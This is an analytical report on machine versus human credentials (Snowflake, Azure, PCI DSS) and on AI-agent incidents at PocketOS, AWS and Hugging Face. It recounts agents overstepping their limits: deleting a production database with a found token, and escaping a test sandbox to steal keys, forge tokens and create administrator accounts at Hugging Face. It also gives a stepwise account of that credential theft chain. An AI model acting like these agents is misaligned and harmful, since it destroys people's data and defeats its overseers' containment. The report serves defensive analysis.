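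Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers logged in with a single factor, so people outside the company do not know how large the remaining problem is.

### What a thief needs to use each credential

A program that uses a key pair signs its login with a private key, as a hardware security key does. Snowflake stores only the public key, so a thief can't get the private key from Snowflake and can't realistically guess it. But the private key is usually a file on the program's machine, and malware that copies files can take it. If nobody replaces the key pair, a private key stolen in 2020 still works in 2024, as the stolen passwords did.

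Snowflake (2025) introduced programmatic access tokens, which by default expire, are tied to a role and need a network policy. A thief can use a copied token as easily as a copied password, but the token expires without anyone having to remember to change it.

A token's expiry date helps only if it comes before a thief uses the token, and an outside company that renews its tokens automatically always has a fresh one to steal. In April 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into Anodot, an analytics company whose software connects to its customers' Snowflake accounts. According to TechRadar's *Snowflake customers suffer data theft attacks after third-party issue*, the group found Anodot's authentication tokens and used them to take data from more than a dozen customers. MFA for the customers' employees would not have helped, because the connection belonged to a program.

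*Network restrictions.* A network policy limits the addresses from which any of these credentials can be used. A thief who copies a key to his own computer can't use it unless his traffic comes from an allowed address. This works best for programs on a few servers with fixed addresses. It is harder to apply to employees who travel, and it doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from one of the allowed servers. If Anodot's customers had accepted only Anodot's addresses, the thieves would have had to work from inside Anodot's systems.

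*Workload identity.* This method does without a long-lived secret. A program on a cloud server would typically log in to Snowflake like this:

1. The program asks the cloud platform for proof of its identity.
2. The platform checks which server or program is asking and returns a signed token that expires soon.
3. The program sends the token to Snowflake.
4. Snowflake checks the platform's signature and finds the service user linked to that identity.

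Snowflake calls this "secretless", but there is still a token, and an intruder who controls the running program can ask for a new one.

The break-in at the cryptocurrency firm shows the limits of removing stored secrets. The intruders reconfigured the firm's automated build system to write its service accounts' tokens to its logs. They then used a highly privileged account's token to move further into the firm's systems. Workload identity would have removed the database credential they later found in the environment variables, but it might not have kept them out of the database, because they already controlled parts of the system where the programs ran.

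| Credential | What a thief must obtain | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | A copy of the password from anywhere | When someone changes it |
| Password with its seed in the same file | That file | When someone changes the password or the seed |
| Key pair | The private key, and its passphrase if it has one | When someone replaces the key pair |
| Expiring token | The token, before it expires | At expiry, or earlier if someone cancels it |
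| Any of the above with a network policy | The credential and a connection from an allowed address | As above |
| Workload identity | Control of the program or its server, or a recent token | Soon after the intruder loses control |

Workload identity is the strongest of these defenses against the use of old passwords stolen from contractors' computers, because an infostealer on a laptop would find no credential that still worked years later. It is also the hardest to use with an outside tool that runs on a platform Snowflake can't verify. A short-lived token with a network policy is probably the next best choice for such a tool.

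### Azure and the payment card rules

Microsoft distinguishes between people and programs in a similar way, but is less strict about what programs may use to sign in. In October 2024 it began to require MFA for the Azure portal, the website for administering its cloud. In October 2025 it began to extend the requirement to command-line tools and programming interfaces when a user creates, changes or deletes something, but not when they only read data.

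Microsoft's MFA requirement depends on the type of account, whether a person or a program uses it. If a script logs in with an ordinary user account, the account needs MFA and the script may stop working. Microsoft advises moving such scripts to workload identities, which are exempt. These include managed identities and also service principals, which can log in with a stored secret. A company could therefore comply by replacing a user's password in a script with an application's secret, and a thief who copied the script could still log in. The application that Midnight Blizzard used would also have been exempt.

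PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment card data, pays more attention to how people use programs' accounts. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, requires MFA for remote access to systems that hold card data. It exempts application and system accounts that perform automated functions. Separate rules for those accounts became mandatory on 31 March 2025:

- The account may have only the access it needs to do its job, and the business has to review this access periodically.
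- If a person can log in with the account interactively, the business must prevent this except in exceptional circumstances. Management must then approve the use, which may last only as long as necessary. The business must also confirm who the person is and be able to trace every action to them.
- Nobody may write the password of an account that allows interactive login into a script, settings file or custom source code.
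- The business must change these accounts' passwords periodically, at intervals based on its own risk analysis, and whenever it suspects a compromise.

Unlike Snowflake, PCI DSS still allows programs to use passwords. Its ban on passwords in scripts exempts accounts that can't be used interactively, so a business that blocks interactive login can leave the password in the script. A thief could copy that password and use it in his own program. But PCI DSS covers a person borrowing a program's account, which Snowflake's labels don't.

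### People labelled as programs

If programs are exempt from MFA, people can avoid MFA by using accounts labelled as programs. For example, an analyst who is tired of typing codes could ask an administrator to relabel her account as a program.

Until the middle of 2026, Snowflake allowed LEGACY_SERVICE users to log in with only a password, even to the web interface. Giving a person's account that label would have left it protected only by a password, like the victims' accounts in 2024. This could also happen by accident, because one of Keboola's tools labels the users it creates as LEGACY_SERVICE by default. Keboola now tells customers to check whether a person or a program uses each account and to change the label to PERSON on those used by people.

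After the final phase, a person whose account is labeled SERVICE can no longer log in with a password, but she can still connect from her laptop with a private key and no second factor. Using a key instead of a password protects her against guessed or reused passwords and fake login pages, but not if an infostealer, the type of malware behind most of the 2024 thefts, copies the key file.

She may not need the new label. Snowflake requires a second factor from people who log in with a password, so unless the customer's own policy restricts login methods, she could remain a PERSON and connect with a private key instead. For people who log in through their employer's single sign-on system, the employer has to require MFA there. The rule ends password-only logins, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone uses two factors.

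Only an administrator can change a user's label, which is an obstacle for the analyst but not for administrators, whose accounts need MFA most. The customer could make mislabelling less useful with a network policy that lets SERVICE users connect only from the servers where its programs run, so that a person could not use the label to log in from a laptop elsewhere. To find people labelled as services, the customer could also look for SERVICE users whose queries vary a lot and stop at lunchtime, although an AI agent's queries may vary as much as a person's.

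### Whether an AI agent counts as a service

An AI agent that works unattended should log in under the rules for programs. It can't touch a security key, and giving it a one-time-code seed creates the same problem as with any other program. Workload identity suits it better than a key file. An ordinary reporting job wouldn't normally print its own key, but an agent that can read files and write messages might do so by mistake or by following instructions in a document it was reading.

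The rest of the service category fits agents less well. Its rules are designed for programs that do roughly what their owners built them to do, so they concentrate on protecting credentials from theft. But an outsider can make an agent a confused deputy without stealing its credential, by getting it to follow instructions in a customer complaint or a web page. Neither workload identity nor a network policy would stop the agent's query.

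Labelling the agent's account PERSON doesn't solve this. If the analyst logs in with a hardware key and starts an agent that uses her session, the agent can send queries all day under her name with all her rights. The label is correct and she did complete MFA, but she may have seen only a few of the queries.

The distinction PCI DSS makes between automated functions and interactive login raises a similar difficulty. An agent that types one command, reads the result and decides on the next looks much like a person at a keyboard. A business that treats this as interactive use has to trace each action to an individual, who may not have been working at the time. If it treats the activity as an automated function instead, the strict conditions for people who borrow the account don't apply.

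Designers disagree about whether agents need a new kind of identity. Snowflake already lets a customer give each agent its own SERVICE user, with a workload identity and access to only the tables it needs. An agent that writes a weekly sales report might get read-only access to three tables. An attacker who tricked the agent could still get the sales figures, but couldn't use it to delete them or read the payroll.

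## Agents that deleted production systems with valid credentials: PocketOS and AWS

An AI agent can also destroy data or cause an outage without an outsider tricking it, breaking in or stealing a password. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company that mainly serves car rental firms. A few months earlier, according to the Financial Times, another coding agent caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

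### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote code with Cursor, a tool whose AI agent can edit files and run commands. On Friday 24 April, the agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what it did:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that PocketOS used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
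2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage area that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to.
3. It looked for a Railway API token, which lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
4. It sent Railway a single request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production (live) database, and the volume's backups went with it.

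Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration happened within 30 minutes. Cooper counted from when he contacted Crane; PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days since the deletion. Railway says PocketOS has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Crane's original post, which millions of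 people read, was written before the recovery and said that three months of bookings were gone.

### What the evidence supports

Railway could check some of Crane's account against its own records. The rest depends on what happened on PocketOS's side.

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| A request with a valid token deleted the production volume | Crane and Railway |
| The token gave access to everything in the account | Crane and Railway |
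| Railway recovered the data | Crane and Railway |
| An AI agent sent the request | Crane, and Railway accepts it |
| The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 | Crane |
| Crane had created the token to manage domains | Crane |
| The agent was working in staging, and nobody told it to delete anything | Crane and the agent's later explanation |
| The agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's later explanation, as Crane quotes it |

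The last claim is the weakest. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and he presents its answer as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had broken its rules. But a language model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, and an angry question about a deleted database tends to produce an apology with plausible reasons. The explanation may still be correct. A log of the agent's steps before the deletion would be better evidence, and Crane's post doesn't include one.

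The confession is also inaccurate on one point. The rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, and a request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command. A human programmer would probably have understood that a ban on destroying code history applied all the more to a customer database. A written instruction to an agent works only if the model generalises the same way, which supports Crane's view that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

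Cursor's role is harder to judge. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but he doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned them on. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Which controls would have helped

MFA at login would have made no difference, because Railway accepts a token without requiring a second factor. Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one by text message. That would be an approval gate, which holds an action until a second party allows it.

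If PocketOS had kept the token in a vault, the agent would not have found it in the file. But companies put credentials in a vault when they consider them sensitive, and Crane thought this one could only manage domains. He says PocketOS would never have stored the token had the company known what it could do. The agent might also have been able to get the token from a vault, if it was running under the account of a programmer who had unlocked the vault for the day.

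Crane and Railway disagree about which limits Railway offered on tokens. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists tokens that cover only one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as staging. The agent found an account token, which covers everything the user can reach. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious when a customer created a token.

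His list addresses only part of the complaint, because these tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. A staging token would have prevented the deletion, unless staging and production shared the volume. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service. A production token would have worked for that, but it might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. A token that could only change domains would have been much safer. The only option on Railway's list with finer permissions is a login method for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

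Crane faced criticism on social media, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, and one Tom's Hardware reader asked why anyone would permit an agent to delete volumes. PocketOS apparently didn't know that it had given an agent this permission.

If the token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway describes the token as long-lived, but neither side says when Crane created it. If he had created it less than an hour earlier to change domains, it would still have worked, and the agent needed only nine seconds. Just-in-time access would have had the same weakness.

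Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a separate server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer can still use any other token it finds there, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Customers who adopt the server also have to find and cancel their old tokens.

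*Delayed deletion* would not have kept PocketOS online, but it would have let Crane undo the damage himself. Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. Anyone who deleted a volume there could undo it within 48 hours, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately.

Railway staff knew about this difference before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer reported on Railway's forum that he had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). He explained that two volumes were in conflict and he had meant to remove the other one. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API bypassed the 48-hour window. Nobody in the thread mentions a recovery or an agent.

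After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the API change on 1 May. The delay was still in force in August, when Railway told a customer in the forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody, including its own staff, could shorten it. This inconveniences customers who want a volume gone, but it means neither an agent nor a persuasive caller can get the delay waived.

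Railway's 48-hour window for restoring a deleted volume can close before anyone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a little-used volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Railway emails a link for restoring the volume, which helps if somebody reads the email over the weekend. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that has the database password and erases the tables inside the volume.

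A delay in deletion can also confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon saw that a volume was still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and then try something more drastic.

*Separate backups.* Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the API request only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. He does not say which copies Railway used for the recovery.

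In either case, Crane could not reach the surviving copies himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion he still did not know whether recovery was possible. He wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they will restore data. A customer can also keep its own copy, but the credential that can delete the original must not be able to reach it. The token in this case covered every workspace in the account, so a second copy in another Railway project would not have been safe. A nightly copy with a different provider, under a login not stored on any programmer's computer, would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

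### Damage without an attacker

The central problem in the break-ins at the US state government and at Snowflake's customers was telling an intruder from the account's owner. There was no intruder at PocketOS, where the agent was doing the company's own work and Railway received a valid token from a legitimate customer. A hardware key would have confirmed that the right person had logged in, and a network policy would presumably have accepted the address. No outsider had induced the agent to act, so it was not a confused deputy either. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that least privilege limits the damage from accidents applies directly here.

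Railway's API treated the request like one from a script. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated systems have always authenticated, sent a command and expected Railway to carry it out. But a person has to write the delete command into a script, and no one at PocketOS had decided to delete the volume.

A similar case seems to have followed in television, where an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

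### The Kiro outage at AWS

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on the AWS outage, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon also sells to customers, change an AWS system in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours.

In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. GeekWire reports that the region was in mainland China. Amazon said that storage, databases and its other services kept running, and that no customer inquired about the interruption. Its reply neither gives a duration nor disputes the 13 hours, so that figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. A spokesperson called the event brief, according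 to The Standard. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

The agent's permissions came from an engineer's role, which The Stack reports had broader permissions than expected. Amazon considers this a problem of access control, not AI autonomy. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that the agent had operator-level permissions and that its changes did not need a second person's approval.

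Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. If a colleague only confirms that an engineer may enter the production system, and the engineer then starts an agent with the same role, nobody has reviewed the agent's plan to delete something, which a review of each change would catch.

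The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon denied that the outage affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

In March a separate dispute began over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. These outages provide little evidence about Kiro, since in the one that involved AI, a person acted on the advice. Still, the deleted reference gave critics a reason to distrust Amazon's explanations. Corey Quinn (2026) wrote in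 *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the company's communications had shifted from "informing" to "coping".

### Wrong permissions or a wrong choice

Amazon says that a misconfigured role caused the December outage, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is a strong argument, because the role permitted the deletion, so a faulty script or a tired engineer could have caused the same outage. On Railway, antjanlaban apparently made much the same mistake as PocketOS's agent, but without using an agent. A narrower role protects against mistakes by agents, scripts and people, and the company doesn't have to predict how an agent will behave. If Amazon had replaced Kiro with a more careful agent but left the role as it was, the next mistake could have been just as damaging. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology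 company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

Critics can accept all of this and still think the agent matters. Most administrators have permissions that would let them do far more damage than they ever will. Organisations tolerate this because administrators usually know what a live system is for and ask a colleague before deleting one. Their judgement is an additional, unwritten control, which an organisation loses when it gives the same role to an agent. Abdelwahab makes a similar argument about Railway's customers. He says people know the difference between staging and production even when the API treats them alike, and that someone who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. However, he gives no figures, and this explanation suits Railway because it draws attention away from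 the company's API.

Amazon is making a claim about what could happen, whereas the critics are concerned with how often it does. Suppose a team makes 5,000 changes a year using a role that is too broad. If people choose a needless deletion once in 50,000 changes, the team can expect one such outage every ten years. If agents do so once in 2,500 changes, it can expect two a year. The role is equally misconfigured in both cases, but a company might reasonably tolerate it only in the first.

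The PocketOS incident supports the critics better than the AWS incident does. At AWS, Kiro apparently used the permissions that came with its engineer's role. At PocketOS, Cursor's agent ran into an obstacle, looked for another credential and used it for something the credential's owner had never intended. A programmer might also take a token from the wrong file, but probably few would then use it to delete a volume without checking what was on it.

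Poor supervision fits both explanations. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give AI tools too much freedom.

### Evidence that would settle it

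Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. It could support this by publishing how many harmful deletions agents and engineers caused per thousand changes, for similar tasks and roles. Totals would be misleading because agents that make ten times as many changes as engineers may cause more outages even if they are more careful. If the tasks aren't similar, agents that get mostly easy ones may look safer than they are.

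Amazon's internal postmortem of the December outage, which The Decoder mentions, would be useful if it records what the engineer asked for, what information Kiro had and whether anyone saw its plan. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal repair in cloud computing, where engineers can often rebuild a system automatically from a stored description. Amazon could give experienced engineers the same information, without telling them the outcome, and ask what they would do. The result would favour Amazon's explanation if most of them also chose to delete the environment, and the critics' explanation if most would have asked a colleague first.

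Amazon could get further evidence from its new peer reviews by hiding from reviewers whether an agent or an engineer proposed a change, then comparing how often they reject agents' deletions and engineers' deletions.

Researchers could also recreate the PocketOS situation in a test system, with a credential mismatch in staging and an overly powerful token in an unrelated file, and give the same task to agents and experienced administrators. Repeated agent runs are cheap, and if an agent deleted nothing in 300 of them, the researchers could be 95% confident that its deletion rate is below about 1%. Administrators' time is expensive, so fewer could be tested, and 50 who deleted nothing would only establish a rate below about 6%. The test could quickly identify an agent that deletes the database in one run out of five, but it could not show that an agent is as careful as people if people make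 this mistake only once in tens of thousands of changes.

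## Shared machine credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took over accounts that belonged to Hugging Face's programs. The agents gained rights at another company, whereas at PocketOS and AWS, an agent misused rights that its own company had left within its reach.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents concluded that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test tasks. To get them, the agents exploited software flaws to escape the test environment and then break into Hugging Face's servers, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

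Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. The two companies' accounts agree on the main events but differ on several details.

### The credentials the agents collected

Hugging Face runs many of its programs on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across groups of servers called clusters. Each program has a machine account. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in "secret objects", which a program can read if its account has permission. The agents went from one credential to the next:

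1. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. It checked that they allowed writing to the site and shared them with the other agents.
2. On 11 July, the agents got into a worker, a program that processes users' datasets. Its settings contained cloud keys and the password of an internal database.
3. From the worker they obtained temporary credentials for the server it ran on, and then tokens for more powerful machine accounts in the same cluster.
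4. That evening they read a secret object with 136 keys. They also took a key for the company's virtual private network (VPN) and a key for signing new tokens.
5. At 22:43 UTC they used the credential of an internal connector, a service that gave access to many clusters, and became administrators of two clusters within a second.

The times and the figure of 136 come from Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026). Delinea sells products for managing privileged access, so it has an interest in treating the intrusion as a credential problem. Delinea counts twelve steps and calls ten of them credential reads, but labels only four as reads. Most of the others use something the agents had already read, so the miscount does not undermine the argument.

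MFA was irrelevant to nearly all of this, because the accounts belonged to programs and no person logs in to them.

| Credential | What it allowed | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| User tokens | Writing to the site as its users | An expiry date, or a search for tokens that users had published |
| Database password | Reading an internal database | A password that expired within minutes, though an intruder still on the worker could get the next one |
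| VPN key | Adding machines to the internal network | Accepting the key only from the company's own build servers |
| Connector credential | Administering the connected clusters | A separate credential for each cluster, with fewer rights |
| Signing key | Issuing valid tokens | Keeping the key in a service that signs on request |

The VPN key belonged to the company's automated build system. Delinea counts 181 times that the agents used it to add a machine to the network, mostly from a server outside Hugging Face. Tailscale, which makes the VPN, confirms that an agent used a stolen key and says that workload identity could have reduced the risk.

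### Many secrets in one place

According to Delinea, Hugging Face wrote that "everything that follows" on that day and the next "descends from" the reading of the secret objects. The agents did not have to search for each password separately, because one permission covered the whole object.

Delinea's count of 136 credentials in the secret object is best taken as an upper limit, because Kubernetes calls every named entry in such an object a key, whether it holds a password or an ordinary setting. OpenAI doesn't give the number, but it lists what the agents took from three secret objects the next day: database credentials, tokens for the company's messaging platform, a private key for its code repositories and dozens of keys for outside services. A total above 100 is plausible.

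Kubernetes grants permission to read a whole object, not single entries within it. If a program needs only three of the 136 keys but all of them are stored in one object, an intruder who takes over the program gets all 136. If Hugging Face stored those three keys in a separate object and gave the program access only to that object, the intruder would get only those three.

Moving the keys to a credential vault would not necessarily have fixed this. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test broke into the company's own infrastructure and read 956 secrets from its cloud-based secrets management service, which is effectively a vault. The secrets included credentials for a security monitoring tool. The agents had an identity with far too much access to the service, as Storm-2949 did when it opened a vault through the vault owner's account.

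### One credential for every cluster

The connector credential caused more damage than any other. Hugging Face had made two mistakes with it, according to Delinea's quotations from the timeline. It had used the same credential for all the connected clusters and put the connector in *system:masters*, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster.

A credential shared across clusters is more likely to be stolen than one used on a single cluster, and its theft does more damage. Suppose a company has ten clusters, and an intruder has a 2% chance of stealing the connector's credential from each, independently. With ten separate credentials, the expected loss is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 clusters. If all ten clusters hold the same credential, the intruder needs to steal it from only one of them to control them all. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the expected loss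 rises to 1.8 clusters, about nine times as many.

Correcting either mistake would have helped. If each cluster had its own full-rights credential, stealing one would have given the agents control of only one cluster. They could also have done less with a shared credential that only listed running programs, because it would not have let them change anything. A company can limit a shared credential to a few rights, as long as those rights are the same everywhere, so Delinea goes too far in saying that nobody can limit the scope of a credential on which every cluster depends.

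The connector also had standing rights. The agents used them late on a Saturday evening, when few employees were probably administering clusters. Just-in-time access with human approval would have required someone to approve or deny the attempt, though it might also have delayed programs that relied on the connector at night.

Delinea says the connector credential was one of the 136 keys, but OpenAI describes a separate connector secret, which the agents read shortly before midnight. If OpenAI is right, splitting up the large object that held the 136 keys would not have protected the connector.

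OpenAI also had a shared machine credential, which many of its research programs used to log in to an internal package server. Agents in unrelated tests used the credential to leave one another messages, and in June they used it to obtain administrator rights on the server.

### What the reported figures measure

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 recorded events. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), a summary of the later timeline, gives daily counts that add up to 17,613 actions. These counts cover the whole campaign, from 9 to 13 July, including the escape from OpenAI's test environment. About 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had read anything from a Hugging Face worker.

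Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Delinea attributes only 271 of them, or 1.5%, to the phases in which the agents moved through the internal systems. The total measures how much the agents attempted, and a small share of the actions did nearly all the damage.

OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to administrator access on several clusters. Delinea puts the start of this period at 10:10 and the end at 22:43 on 11 July, which is 12 hours and 33 minutes. But OpenAI's list of events has the first confirmed command on a worker at 16:07, which would mean less than seven hours to the 22:43 step. The two companies may be counting from different starting points. Either way, 13 hours is a safe upper limit.

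The number of clusters is less certain. OpenAI says the agents used the connector to list about 54 destinations, which means only that they saw about 54 directory entries. It says they gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged program in another. Hugging Face's account is broader. According to Delinea, the same pattern of access appeared on every cluster where the connector had full rights, and the agents reached most of them. Both accounts could be true if the agents logged in to many clusters but changed something in only a few. Neither company has published a list that would settle the question.

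### Limits that held

One of OpenAI's agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained the temporary credentials of a single worker's server. The credentials let it read details of that server and of the program running there. When it tried to list the rest of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets, the cluster denied the requests. The credentials were genuine and unexpired, so only their narrow scope stopped the agent.

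Another agent gained more access from a similar starting position. According to Delinea, it used the identity of a server with limited rights to request new tokens for a storage program with much wider rights. An account that can reset an administrator's password can also gain wider rights this way. In both cases, a list of the account's direct permissions understates the access it can gain.

Delinea lists several other refusals. The cloud platform denied every attempt to make changes with the worker's server credentials, and the agents met 84 denials when they tried to access the credential store and the clusters' keys. They never reached the main production database because it accepted connections only from approved addresses.

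These limits partly explain why the damage was modest. Delinea reports that the agents read one internal database without changing it, and that the only customer content they reached was five datasets of test solutions. The agents' aims also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive cloud command was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The platform would have refused those commands even without the dry-run setting, but an intruder who wanted to delete data could have used the administrator rights on the clusters to destroy a great deal.

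### Why short lifetimes fail against a signing key

Many systems limit the damage from stolen tokens by making tokens expire quickly. A central service writes the program's name and an expiry time into each token and signs it with a private key, as in workload identity logins. Servers accept any unexpired token with a valid signature.

A thief who copies a one-hour token halfway through its lifetime can use it for 30 minutes. If he steals the private key used to sign tokens, he can issue his own, with any name and expiry time that the servers accept, until every server stops trusting that key. In five days, he could issue 120 one-hour tokens, one after another. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes would only mean he had to issue them more often.

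The agents took a signing key from Hugging Face and used it to forge tokens. Delinea, relying on the July timeline, says that Hugging Face saw the agents use these tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's later report says that an agent also used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

On 13 July, agents in a test at OpenAI stole the key that the company's package server used to sign its tokens. The key was still valid on 19 July, after that test had ended, when agents running on a different model found it among files the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to issue themselves a new administrator token, which the server accepted. OpenAI notes that agents who can create new administrator credentials don't need to leave a hidden program behind in order to return.

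Replacing a signing key also disrupts legitimate users. When the servers stop accepting the old key, they reject every token signed with it, and all the programs need new tokens at about the same time. In a routine replacement, a company can avoid this by accepting both keys until the old tokens expire. After a theft, doing so would also prolong the thief's access.

Delinea recommends that programs call a signing service and never hold the key. An intruder who controlled a program could still request tokens in its name, but only until the company removed him, and the service would record each request.

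### Revocation at the two companies

OpenAI first revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face, because it had found that they had taken over its package server. It shut the server down and, over two days, stopped giving new research programs the shared credential. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet by another route. Revoking credentials did not stop agents that could find new flaws and still had the same reason to look for them.

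Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off the agents' network access, according to noze. The company's monitoring system had combined the warning signs correctly but failed to raise the alert's priority or notify the on-call team. By 16 July, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, begun replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It eventually replaced all the tokens and credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered. It also shut down the connector and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch.

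This was a sensible reaction to uncertainty, because the agents had encoded the data they sent out, and an ordinary scan of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, the rest would still have worked.

OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day to replace credentials it had found among the agents' files, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which was one clue that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion.

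### What the agents' speed implies

Replacing credentials by hand is too slow to contain such an intrusion. OpenAI dates the theft of the VPN key to 20:18 on 11 July, and noze dates its first use to 21:23, 65 minutes later. If an engineer had noticed the theft at once and needed ten minutes to replace each credential and check that nothing had broken, she would have replaced six before the key was first used. Replacing all 136 would have taken her more than 22 hours.

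Even that comparison makes manual rotation look better than it is. The agents entered the internal database six minutes after gaining full control of a server. If the engineer replaces a password while the agents still control the program that uses it, they can read the new one. She has to remove the agents or cut the connection before she replaces the credentials. Automatic rotation makes the replacement faster, but she still has to remove or disconnect the agents first.

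Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Human intruders can also be fast, as Storm-2949 was, but agents can test many more routes at once and immediately replace any that fail. They are therefore more likely to find a shared credential that a human team might have missed in a weekend.

A company can prepare by deciding in advance which few credentials matter most. At Hugging Face these would have been the connector credential, the signing key and the VPN key. A tested procedure for disabling all three within a minute would have helped more than a plan to replace 136 keys without prioritizing them. It would also have interrupted some of the company's own work, so someone needs the authority to use it at any hour without waiting for a meeting.

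### Secrets left in public

In May, during other OpenAI training runs, the agents had already found and used several publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens. During the July campaign, an agent also found another company's customer credentials in a public archive of pasted text, and the agents used that account to store files and stolen credentials.

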